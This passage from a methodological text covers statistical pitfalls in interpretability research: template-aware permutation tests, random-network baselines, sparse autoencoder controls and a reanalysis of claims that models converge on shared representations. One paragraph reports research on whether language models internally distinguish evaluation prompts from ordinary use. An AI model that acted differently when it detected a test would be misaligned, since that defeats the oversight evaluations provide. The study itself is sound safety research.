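| All weights | The input and the architecture explain the result by themselves. | Training may have changed only the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the input. |

Shuffling pairings suits claims about two systems. To test whether two language models represent sentences alike, a researcher keeps both sets of activations and shuffles which sentence in one model is paired with which sentence in the other. Each model's activations keep their overall shape, so similarity that comes from shape alone remains after shuffling and doesn't count as evidence. Mahale's size-matched random circuits use the same logic, fixing a circuit's size and randomising its connections.

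### Prompts that share a template

Shuffling labels gives a valid p-value only if the shuffled units are exchangeable. Prompt datasets often break this condition, because researchers write a few templates and fill in names and places to get hundreds of sentences.

Suppose the probe researcher's sentences come from six templates, three about past events and three not. Sentences from one template share most of their words, so the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong. If each template supplies $m$ sentences, and the probe's successes on two of them have correlation $r$, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

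$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

With 200 held-out sentences from six templates, $m$ is about 33, and a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 0.073. A score of 0.60 is then 1.4 standard deviations above guessing rather than 2.8.

If she shuffles the 200 labels one by one, she breaks up the templates and gets a null distribution that is too narrow. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns of the same mistake in genetics, noting that permutation tests give invalid results when they ignore dependence between individuals.

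The unit to shuffle is therefore the template. Six templates split three and three allow only

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

labellings, so p cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05. Running 999 shuffles doesn't help, because they only repeat the same 20 labellings, and about one in twenty reproduces the real one. For a refitted probe the limit is actually 0.10. Swapping every yes for a no reverses all the probe's predictions and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the real labelling always ties with its mirror image. Ten templates would allow 252 labellings and a limit of 0.008.

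She also has to hold out whole templates. If every template appears in both the training and the held-out sentences, the probe can learn an arbitrary label for each template, and the shuffled scores will be close to 1.

### Shuffling within blocks and pairs

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem with repeated scans of one person. The solution, according to *Multi-level block permutation*, is to treat a block of observations, rather than a single observation, as the basic unit. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways to do this. Under whole-block exchangeability, researchers move each block as a unit and keep the order inside it. Under within-block exchangeability, they shuffle observations only within each block.

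For prompts, the choice depends on whether labels vary within a template. If each template has a single label, she should shuffle labels across whole templates. If she writes every template in both forms, such as "Anna walked home" and "Anna walks home", she can shuffle the labels within each pair, as Vicidomini did with his true and false sentences. Each pair then keeps one label of each kind, so differences between templates can't make the classes look different.

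Filling a template with different names produces pairs that are near-copies, so all the pairs from one template should swap together. Six templates written both ways then have $2^6 = 64$ swap patterns. Each pattern has a mirror image that gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. The six templates can therefore reach significance in the paired design, although they couldn't when each had only one label.

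### A target with too few pairs

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, built this kind of limit into their test. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured whether it preferred the answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct, but raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the preference. To find up to 12 attention heads that cause the shift, they ranked the model's 384 heads, screened a shortlist, and then added heads one at a time. They favoured heads that removed the shift when switched off and reproduced it when given average outputs from prompts with the other count.

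To build the null distribution, they matched each 50-B prompt with a 150-B prompt, swapped the "low" and "high" labels within each pair at random, and reran the whole search. They repeated this 99 times. If an ordering of the symbols had fewer than eight distinct pairs for either selection or evaluation, they called it untestable and gave no p-value.

This excluded three of their four orderings. When all the Bs come first, for example, only one prompt has 50 Bs and only one has 150, so a batch of 96 rows repeats the same pair 96 times. Treating the rows as independent would have produced a small p-value from a single comparison. The fourth ordering was random and supplied enough distinct pairs. None of the 99 shuffles matched its score, which gives p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 shuffles allow.

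That rejection is weaker evidence about the heads than it looks. The test statistic can't exceed the size of the shift, and random swaps make the shifts in different pairs cancel. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the shift for random orderings was about 3.2, and with 96 pairs, random swaps would typically shrink it to about 0.3. Heads that explained only a third of the real shift would therefore probably have scored higher than all 99 shuffles.

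The paired-label test rules out the possibility that the search produced its score from prompts where the count makes no difference. It doesn't test whether these heads matter more than others. To test that, Li and colleagues compared them with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Switching off the selected heads removed 87% of the shift, compared with 7% for the random sets, which is much better evidence that these heads matter than the paired-label result.

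### One shuffle for a whole curve of layers

To find the layer where a concept first becomes readable, researchers commonly pick the first layer where the probe's score exceeds a threshold and stays above it for a few layers. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages and a weak signal that started at stage 20. When the rule required three consecutive stages above the threshold, it put the signal's start at stage 1.

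The cause was correlation between neighbouring stages, which they had set to 0.9 because each transformer layer changes the previous one only slightly. With correlation that high, a lucky score at one stage tends to come with lucky scores at nearby stages. With independent stages, the same rule gave stage 22. Requiring five correlated stages gave exactly 20, but the bootstrap interval still ran from 0 to 22, so the exact answer was probably partly luck.

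They then applied the five-layer rule to Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins bound to other molecules. Their probes identified which residues, the links in a protein's chain, line a binding pocket. They shuffled the pocket labels within each protein, so each protein kept the same number of pocket residues, and used the same shuffle at all 48 layers. Each of the 100 shuffles therefore gave a complete curve of scores across layers, with realistic correlation between layers. The threshold at each layer was the fifth-highest of its 100 shuffled scores.

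Because they kept the curves, they could also measure how often the rule finds a start when there is none. They tested each shuffled curve against thresholds computed from the other 99, since including a curve in its own threshold would make the error rate look too low. The last column below shows the rate independent layers would give.

| Consecutive layers required | Shuffled curves with a false start | If layers were independent |
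|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers lowers the error rate of a rule that needs one layer, but greatly raises it for a rule that needs several in a row. A researcher who calculated the three-layer rule's error rate as 0.05³ would think the rule was much stricter than it is. The measured rates are rough, since a rate of 5% from 100 curves is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

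This check can find a bad rule, but it can't tell whether the shuffle itself is suitable. Pocket residues cluster together in the protein, and shuffling them one by one destroys the clustering as well as any link to the activations. The thresholds may be too low as a result, and the measured error rate couldn't reveal that because it comes from the same shuffles. This would hardly matter in this study, because even in the group of proteins with the weakest signal, the first-layer score was about 2.2 times the guessing rate, while the threshold was only about 1.25 times.

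Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned to compare four groups of proteins by the layer where the signal started. All four groups exceeded the threshold at every layer, so the start was the first layer for each. The researchers reported that this comparison was uninformative and used a second measure they had declared in advance, the depth by which 90% of the later improvement had accumulated.

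### Arbitrary labels and random directions

A probe can score well by memorising words. If it learns that "walk" is usually a verb, it can label parts of speech without the activations containing any grammar beyond the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much of a score could come from this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the two steps. The researcher gives each distinct word a random part of speech, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. "Walk" might become a pronoun everywhere it appears. The probe's selectivity is

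$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Ordinary shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to held-out text, so the probe can only guess there. The labels in a control task do follow such a rule, and a probe can score well on them by memorising words. The probe researcher could assign each verb form an arbitrary yes or no. If her probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, memorising verbs would be enough to explain her 0.60.

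In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, one layer of ELMo, an early language model, had about the same tagging accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

There are two good objections to treating selectivity as a pure measure of what the network encodes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a random network, so it also depends on how easily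 a probe can distinguish words using the representation. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is too flexible or that the network represents word identity well.

Random directions are a control for a different claim. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction in activation space that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts. It replaced the fitted direction with random ones at every layer of six models. The random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5, while the fitted direction reached 0.7 or more.

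The average AUROC for random directions had to be near 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely to come up and their AUROCs add up to 1. Individual random directions also stayed close to 0.5, which this symmetry does not guarantee, so separating the prompts takes more than an arbitrary direction. The comparison doesn't show what the fitted direction tracks, because the test prompts came from a benchmark and the ordinary ones from a collection of real conversations, and the two sets may differ in length, topic and style as well as in whether they are tests.

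A random rotation turns all the activations together and preserves every distance and angle between them. If the probe researcher leaves her activations unchanged or only centres them, the ridge probe described earlier would make the same predictions after a rotation, so this null is useless to her. It can help test a claim that a single neuron represents the concept, because rotation mixes the neurons.

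### Beating chance without beating a random network

In the second half of the film-review demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple probe on each layer of the random BERT network predicts sentiment better than guessing. The correlations in the first half were weak, but in the paper's harder cases the score is far above chance and a random network scores about as well. Correcting for selection is necessary, but it can't remove these cases.

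An appendix proposes a test for them. The researcher makes $B$ random versions of the network, runs the same analysis on each with the real labels, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | What is random | Result |
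|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | All layers beat guessing by a wide margin, but none is distinguishable from the random networks. |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random networks, by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the random networks. |

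A probe may be able to read sentiment from a random network because reviewers use words like "dull" and "superb", which the network scrambles but doesn't erase. Averaging its activations over a review gives the probe something like a list of the review's words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and the test may have lacked the power to detect it. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word embeddings.

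The experiment with places separates what the embeddings contribute from what the layers add. The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance in location. After random layers are applied, this falls to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers explain more than the random ones. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, the layers would have seemed to add geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

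The difference between the two nulls becomes clearer with more data. Suppose the probe researcher gathers 2,000 held-out sentences and her best score is still 0.60. None of 999 sweeps on shuffled labels comes close, so p = 0.001. She then makes 99 random networks and runs all 48 settings on each. The best scores average 0.59, and 31 of them reach 0.60, so her p-value against random networks is (31 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.32. As the number of sentences grows, the scores for random networks bunch around whatever the input words alone can give. The scores for shuffled labels bunch around 0.50, so even a very weak signal from the input words becomes significant against them.

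As with shuffled labels, she has to repeat the search on every random network. The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* test the layers one at a time, so they don't correct for picking the best layer. The test also takes more compute than shuffling labels, because she has to run the sentences through every new network.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes.

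- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the seed, dataset or tuning, or the researcher skipped a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measure and claim.** The researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

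The film-review demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. A selection-aware null addresses one part of estimation error, and random networks help with many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

Its example is a tiny network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. No number of inputs or shuffles can separate these two circuits, but an intervention can. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, though, researchers usually don't know which interventions would separate the candidates.

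### Features found in random networks

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find candidate features without choosing a concept in advance. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction, or feature, represents.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. To score the features automatically, they had a language model explain what activates each feature, then had a language model use the explanation to judge whether highlighted words activated it. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, and the gap between them was wider in the smallest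 models.

They also included a control in which every word received a fresh random vector each time it appeared. This control scored near chance, so the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. The random networks probably score well because a given word always enters them as the same vector, which makes "activates on this word" an accurate explanation. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The usual score doesn't detect this effect of training.

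The choice of how to randomise a network can also favour a result. Heap and colleagues used the weights from before training in one version, and in others drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were more similar to the trained network than the untrained original was. A researcher could therefore make a trained network look more distinctive by using the untrained original as the baseline, so this choice belongs in the record with the others.

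Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language models unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. This tests whether the autoencoder must learn its directions to score well. The partly randomised autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

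One of the three baselines is only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in the paper's main model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability and was only 6% worse on reconstruction, but part of its success may come from learning.

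Their experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

### Objections to random-network tests

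*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, including random baselines and cross-validated autoencoders, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is its reply to researchers who would expect better methods to fix the failures without new statistics. The autoencoder results support the reply, since the random baselines exposed the weakness of the scores.

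The paper accepts that a network may implement one particular algorithm, as a realist might argue, even if several explanations fit. But we still need evidence that identifies that algorithm, and choosing the simplest explanation won't always identify it. In the tiny network with two components, the circuit containing only A is as simple as the one containing only B, so no neutral preference for simplicity can distinguish them.

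Others prefer to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. The paper accepts this for passive observations. But researchers often claim that a component carries out a step of a computation, and testing that claim requires intervening on the component.

The pragmatic objection is harder to dismiss. If a probe reliably flags dangerous outputs on new data, its users may not care whether a random network would support an equally good one. The paper answers that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious results if it has no null or estimate of uncertainty. That justifies comparing the probe with a baseline, but not necessarily with a random network. For a practical tool, a simple classifier that takes the text as input may be a more useful comparison, because if it works as well as the probe, the activations are unnecessary.

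## A worked case: do large models converge on the same representations?

Two of the techniques described above, shuffling the pairings between two systems and repeating a search over layers, have changed how researchers interpret a well-known claim about neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learned from different kinds of data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and networks supposedly recover the same world from either.

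### What the original study measured

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model, then measured how far the two models agreed about which items were similar. They repeated this for many pairs of models. Language models that were better at predicting web text agreed more with the vision models, and this trend is the researchers' main evidence for convergence across images and text. The highest agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

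Nobody knew which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. They took this practice from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brains. This practice is a sensible way to look for a match, but more layers mean more chances of a high score, and the more capable models in a family usually have more layers.

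Their appendix discloses several other choices. They averaged the language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also tried putting the caption into a prompt, which gave a similar trend with slightly lower scores. The first similarity measure they tried showed only a very weak trend, so they switched to another, explaining that the first also requires models to agree about unrelated things, such as exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. That is a good reason, although they give it after describing the weak result.

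### Two measures of similarity

The measure they abandoned is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the researcher makes a table with one row and one column per item, and fills it with the inner products of the items' centred activations. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations, with one row per item, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

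where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two tables are proportional. CKA is a global measure because every pair of items contributes to it.

The measure they adopted, mutual nearest neighbours, is local. For each item, the researcher finds the $k$ closest items in each model and records what share of them the two models have in common. The score is the average over items. Here is an invented example with five items and $k = 2$:

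| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, sheep | sheep, field | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, sheep | dog, sheep | 2 of 2 |
| Sheep | dog, wolf | wolf, field | 1 of 2 |
| Tractor | field, sheep | field, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Field | tractor, sheep | tractor, sheep | 2 of 2 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7, but two models that picked neighbours at random would score 0.5 on average. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ with 1,024 items, where chance agreement is far lower.

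### Wide models look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first comes from width, the number of coordinates in a layer's activations.

Suppose two models have widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ and their activations are unrelated, with every coordinate independent and of variance 1. The numerator of CKA depends on the covariance between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but an estimate from $n$ items has a variance of $1/(n-1)$. CKA squares these errors, so they can't cancel out, and their expected sum is

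$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

After normalisation, the chance score for two models of equal width $d$ is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is of order $d/n$ when $d$ is small compared with $n$. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.50 at width 1,024 and about 0.89 at width 8,192.

This happens because unrelated items are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each table therefore has large values on the diagonal, where an item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. Real activations vary along fewer directions than their width suggests, so their chance scores should be lower than this formula gives.

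Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoid the problem. If the models are unrelated, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

which doesn't depend on width. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 0.0098.

### Deep models get more tries

The second distortion comes from picking the best pair of layers. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $M = L_A L_B$ layer pairs. Suppose each pair's chance score has mean $\mu$ and exceeds it by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores exceeds $\mu$ by that much is then at most

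$$M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This bound falls below 1 only when $t$ is larger than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, so the best score is unlikely to be much further above the mean than that. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best score is at most $\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$ for a constant $C$. This holds however the layers are correlated, but the actual expected value may be lower.

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of layer pairs. Two 2-layer models have 4 pairs, which puts the ceiling at $\sqrt{2 \log 4}$, or about 1.7, times the spread. Two 128-layer models have 16,384 pairs, 4,096 times as many, which raises the ceiling to about 4.4 times the spread. This increase matters only if the spread is large enough.

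Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of depth with artificial models whose layers were independent random numbers, with a width of eight times the number of items. The best CKA score rose as they increased the depth from 2 to 128 layers, even though the models shared no structure. Neighbouring layers in real models resemble each other, so the same increase in depth should inflate their scores less.

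They also tried correcting each layer pair separately, using its own 5% threshold, and then taking the best corrected score, but this score still rose with depth. At 128 layers, about 820 of the 16,384 pairs exceed their thresholds by chance, and taking the maximum selects the largest of these chance excesses. The rise disappeared only when they used maxT, applying each shuffle of the pairings to all layers.

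### Turning the null into a score

A p-value doesn't measure how similar two models are, so Gröger and colleagues also define a calibrated score. Let $T$ be the best score on the real pairing, and let $\tau$ be the 95th percentile of the best scores, counting the shuffled ones and the real one together. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

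A calibrated score of 1 still means perfect similarity, and 0 means the real score did not exceed the threshold.

Suppose two pairs of models have the same true similarity, a CKA of 0.20, the value the researcher would measure with unlimited items. In one pair, each model's width equals the number of items, and in the other it is eight times that number. For simplicity, each threshold is the average chance score.

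| | Narrow pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CKA | 0.600 | 0.911 |
| Threshold | 0.500 | 0.889 |
| Calibrated score | 0.100/0.500 = 0.20 | 0.022/0.111 = 0.20 |

The wide models look much more alike on raw scores, but the calibrated scores correctly show no difference. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of items stays fixed, raw CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity.

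The actual threshold is a 95th percentile, so it is higher than the average. If both thresholds in the example were 0.006 higher, the narrow pair's calibrated score would fall to 0.19 and the wide pair's to 0.15. The wide pair loses more because its threshold is closer to 1. Subtracting a significance threshold therefore understates similarity, and can understate it most for the widest models, which could flatten a real trend. It also makes the score depend on sample size, because fewer items give a higher threshold. A calibrated score of 0 means only that the study could not detect similarity.

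This probably didn't drive the main results. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1% and 10% thresholds, the calibrated scores changed slightly but the trends stayed similar. In their artificial data, subtracting the average chance score also removed the effect of width.

### The trend in 204 pairs of models

They then reanalysed the original claim using 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 model pairs, formed from 12 language models and 17 vision models. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of image–caption pairs. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

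| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the version defined above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (leaves out the diagonal) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears while the local one remains. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near which others. They found the same contrast when they compared language models with video models.

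Global similarity remained, but its tendency to increase with capability weakened. All 204 pairs were significantly similar on both kinds of measure, most with p ≈ 0.002, the smallest value that 500 shuffles allow.

The local result held up after calibration because the correction was small. The chance score is 0.0098, and if items behaved independently, searching several hundred layer pairs would raise the threshold only to about 0.013. Correction would then reduce a raw score of 0.16 to 0.15. The calibration confirms that the neighbour scores aren't an artefact of width or depth, but it was unlikely to change their trend.

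It also doesn't undermine the original paper's main evidence, because Huh and colleagues relied on mutual nearest neighbours and had already found only a very weak trend with CKA. A very weak trend is hard to reconcile with a raw correlation of 0.86, although a line with a shallow slope can still have a high correlation if the points lie close to it.

The new null repeats the search over layers but none of the earlier choices. Gröger and colleagues took the averaging over tokens and the preference for nearest neighbours from a study that had tried alternatives and found weaker signals. A few extra tries can't explain a score of 0.16 when chance gives 0.01. Extra tries could have affected the trend more, because Huh and colleagues changed measures partly because they had seen a weak trend.

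### Is a correlation of 0.45 a vanished trend?

For linear CKA, the share of variance that capability accounts for (the squared correlation) falls from 74% to 20%, which is still not negligible. The estimate is also quite uncertain, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models from three families. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.81, which includes both no trend and a strong one.

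The remaining trend also depends on which vision models are included. Gröger and colleagues report the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA when the activations are centred, for a subset of 48 pairs with only four vision models from one family. On this subset, its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31, compared with a remaining trend of 0.45 for the same measure with a different set of vision models.

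Unbiased CKA gives the best evidence that the trend vanished. It leaves out the diagonal, which removes the average effect of width without any shuffling. Before calibration, switching from linear to unbiased CKA lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.65, roughly the drop expected from correcting for width alone. Calibration then removes the remaining 0.65, most of which presumably came from the search over layers or from differences between models in how widely chance scores vary.

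This split is only suggestive, because correlations don't add up like shares of a total. A cleaner experiment would fix one layer pair for each pair of models in advance, so that only width could inflate the score, and compare the result with the full search. The two versions of CKA also end up puzzlingly far apart, at 0.45 and −0.01. They estimate the same quantity, so if calibration had fully removed both distortions, they should roughly agree.

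Taking the maximum of raw CKA scores may be part of the reason. Activations spread along more directions in some layers than in others, so chance scores differ between layer pairs. A raw maximum can therefore miss a real match between layers where chance scores are low. Standardising the scores first, as with probe settings on different scales, would reduce this problem.

### Agreement about neighbours and agreement about distances

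Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. At its narrowest setting, raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than chance. However, at that setting almost any two different items count as completely dissimilar, so nearly all the values off the tables' diagonals are close to zero. With so little to compare, the test could easily miss real agreement about distances.

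*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the contrast between local and global measures mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree of 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

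With the same 204-pair set-up and calibration, they found that tree overlap also generally increases with capability. Tree overlap has a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that models also converge on global structure, as long as the measure ignores distances.

That conclusion is doubtful, because much of the tree is local. Unless there are ties, the tree includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two of the 1,024 items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. Two models that agreed only about close neighbours would therefore still share many links, which may be why the two measures track each other so closely. You et al. acknowledge that individual links can be short, but argue that the tree is global because it has to connect every item. A score based only on the links between distant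 clusters would be a more convincing test.

Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the neighbours or links that two models share, but gave each one a weight that falls as the models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\theta}\right).$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' distances, each divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in its model, and $\theta$ sets the tolerance. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at $\theta = 1$, 0.39 at $\theta = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\theta = 0.01$.

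| Tolerance θ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A fall like this is inevitable as the tolerance shrinks, as You and colleagues point out. The figures for neighbours are about what we would expect if the two models' distances differed by 16% on average. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much the distances themselves vary.

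You et al. put more weight on the trend, which flattens as the tolerance shrinks. Permutation tests within model families confirmed that it weakens for both neighbours and trees. The flattening is better evidence that distances converge less than neighbours do. However, the strictest scores depend on the few links whose lengths happen to match almost exactly, and the resulting noise could also flatten a trend.

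### What the reanalysis means for the hypothesis

Weak agreement about distances is a problem for the theory behind the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues showed mathematically that, in an idealised world where images and text carry the same information, certain learning methods would learn the same table of similarities. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this implies the same distances between items, which comparing mutual nearest neighbours doesn't measure. So even the original evidence supported a weaker claim than the theory predicted.

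Gröger and colleagues describe their version as a refinement of the hypothesis. Models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours, but models can share neighbours without sharing geometry. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes the reanalysis as a sign that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. That is a fair reading of the CKA trend, but chance accounts for only about 0.01 of a neighbour score of 0.16.

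Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenge the neighbour result itself in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that 1,024 items are too few to measure fine detail. With so few items, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include some that are only vaguely related to it, because nothing closer is available. Two models can then agree on neighbours just by agreeing on broad categories.

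Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still far above the chance level for a collection that size, which is less than one in a million, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The 15 million items came from a different source, which could explain some of the drop, but the score also fell sharply in a collection of a million Wikipedia items. Scores for pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't automatically lower the score.

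When Koepke and colleagues scaled the neighbourhood with the collection, so that it always held the closest 1% of items, agreement between images and text remained stable. This supports their view that the models share coarse categories but not fine detail. The trend towards greater agreement in more capable language models was also much weaker in the million-item collection, and it levelled off for recent models even in the original set-up.

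Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this. A caption leaves out much of what an image contains, which should limit how well the two align, and they found that longer captions improved alignment. But Koepke and colleagues report that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced fine-grained agreement.

Calibration couldn't have revealed the problem, because agreement that an image and its caption are both about cars is enough to beat shuffled pairings.

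## When the search cannot be rerun

A selection-aware null corrects only for a search that the researcher can repeat on shuffled data. If the probe researcher chose layer 9 because the yes and no points seemed to separate in a plot, she has no code to make the same judgement about 999 shuffled plots. She also can't repeat choices she has half forgotten, such as a probe she tried last month and dropped, or choices made in earlier papers that searched the same public dataset. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies searches by AI agents, which a researcher can replay on altered data, and excludes the human's own revisions because nobody can replay those.

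### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

The simplest alternative is to test the chosen setting on data the search didn't use. The researcher can explore her 200 sentences however she likes, as long as she then settles on one analysis and runs it once on new sentences. The resulting p-value is valid even without a record of the search, because she couldn't have chosen the analysis to fit sentences she hadn't seen.

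What she can claim depends on what is new in the test.

| What is new | What a success supports | What could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the same templates | The probe works on other sentences written this way. | It may rely on the wording of those templates. |
| Templates | The probe works on wordings it has not met. | All the templates may share a flaw, such as longer sentences about the past. |
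| Training seeds of the language model | Networks trained by this recipe tend to carry the information. | Another recipe may give a different result. |
| Language models | The finding extends beyond one model. | One success is a single case, and "layer 9" may mean little in a model with 32 layers. |

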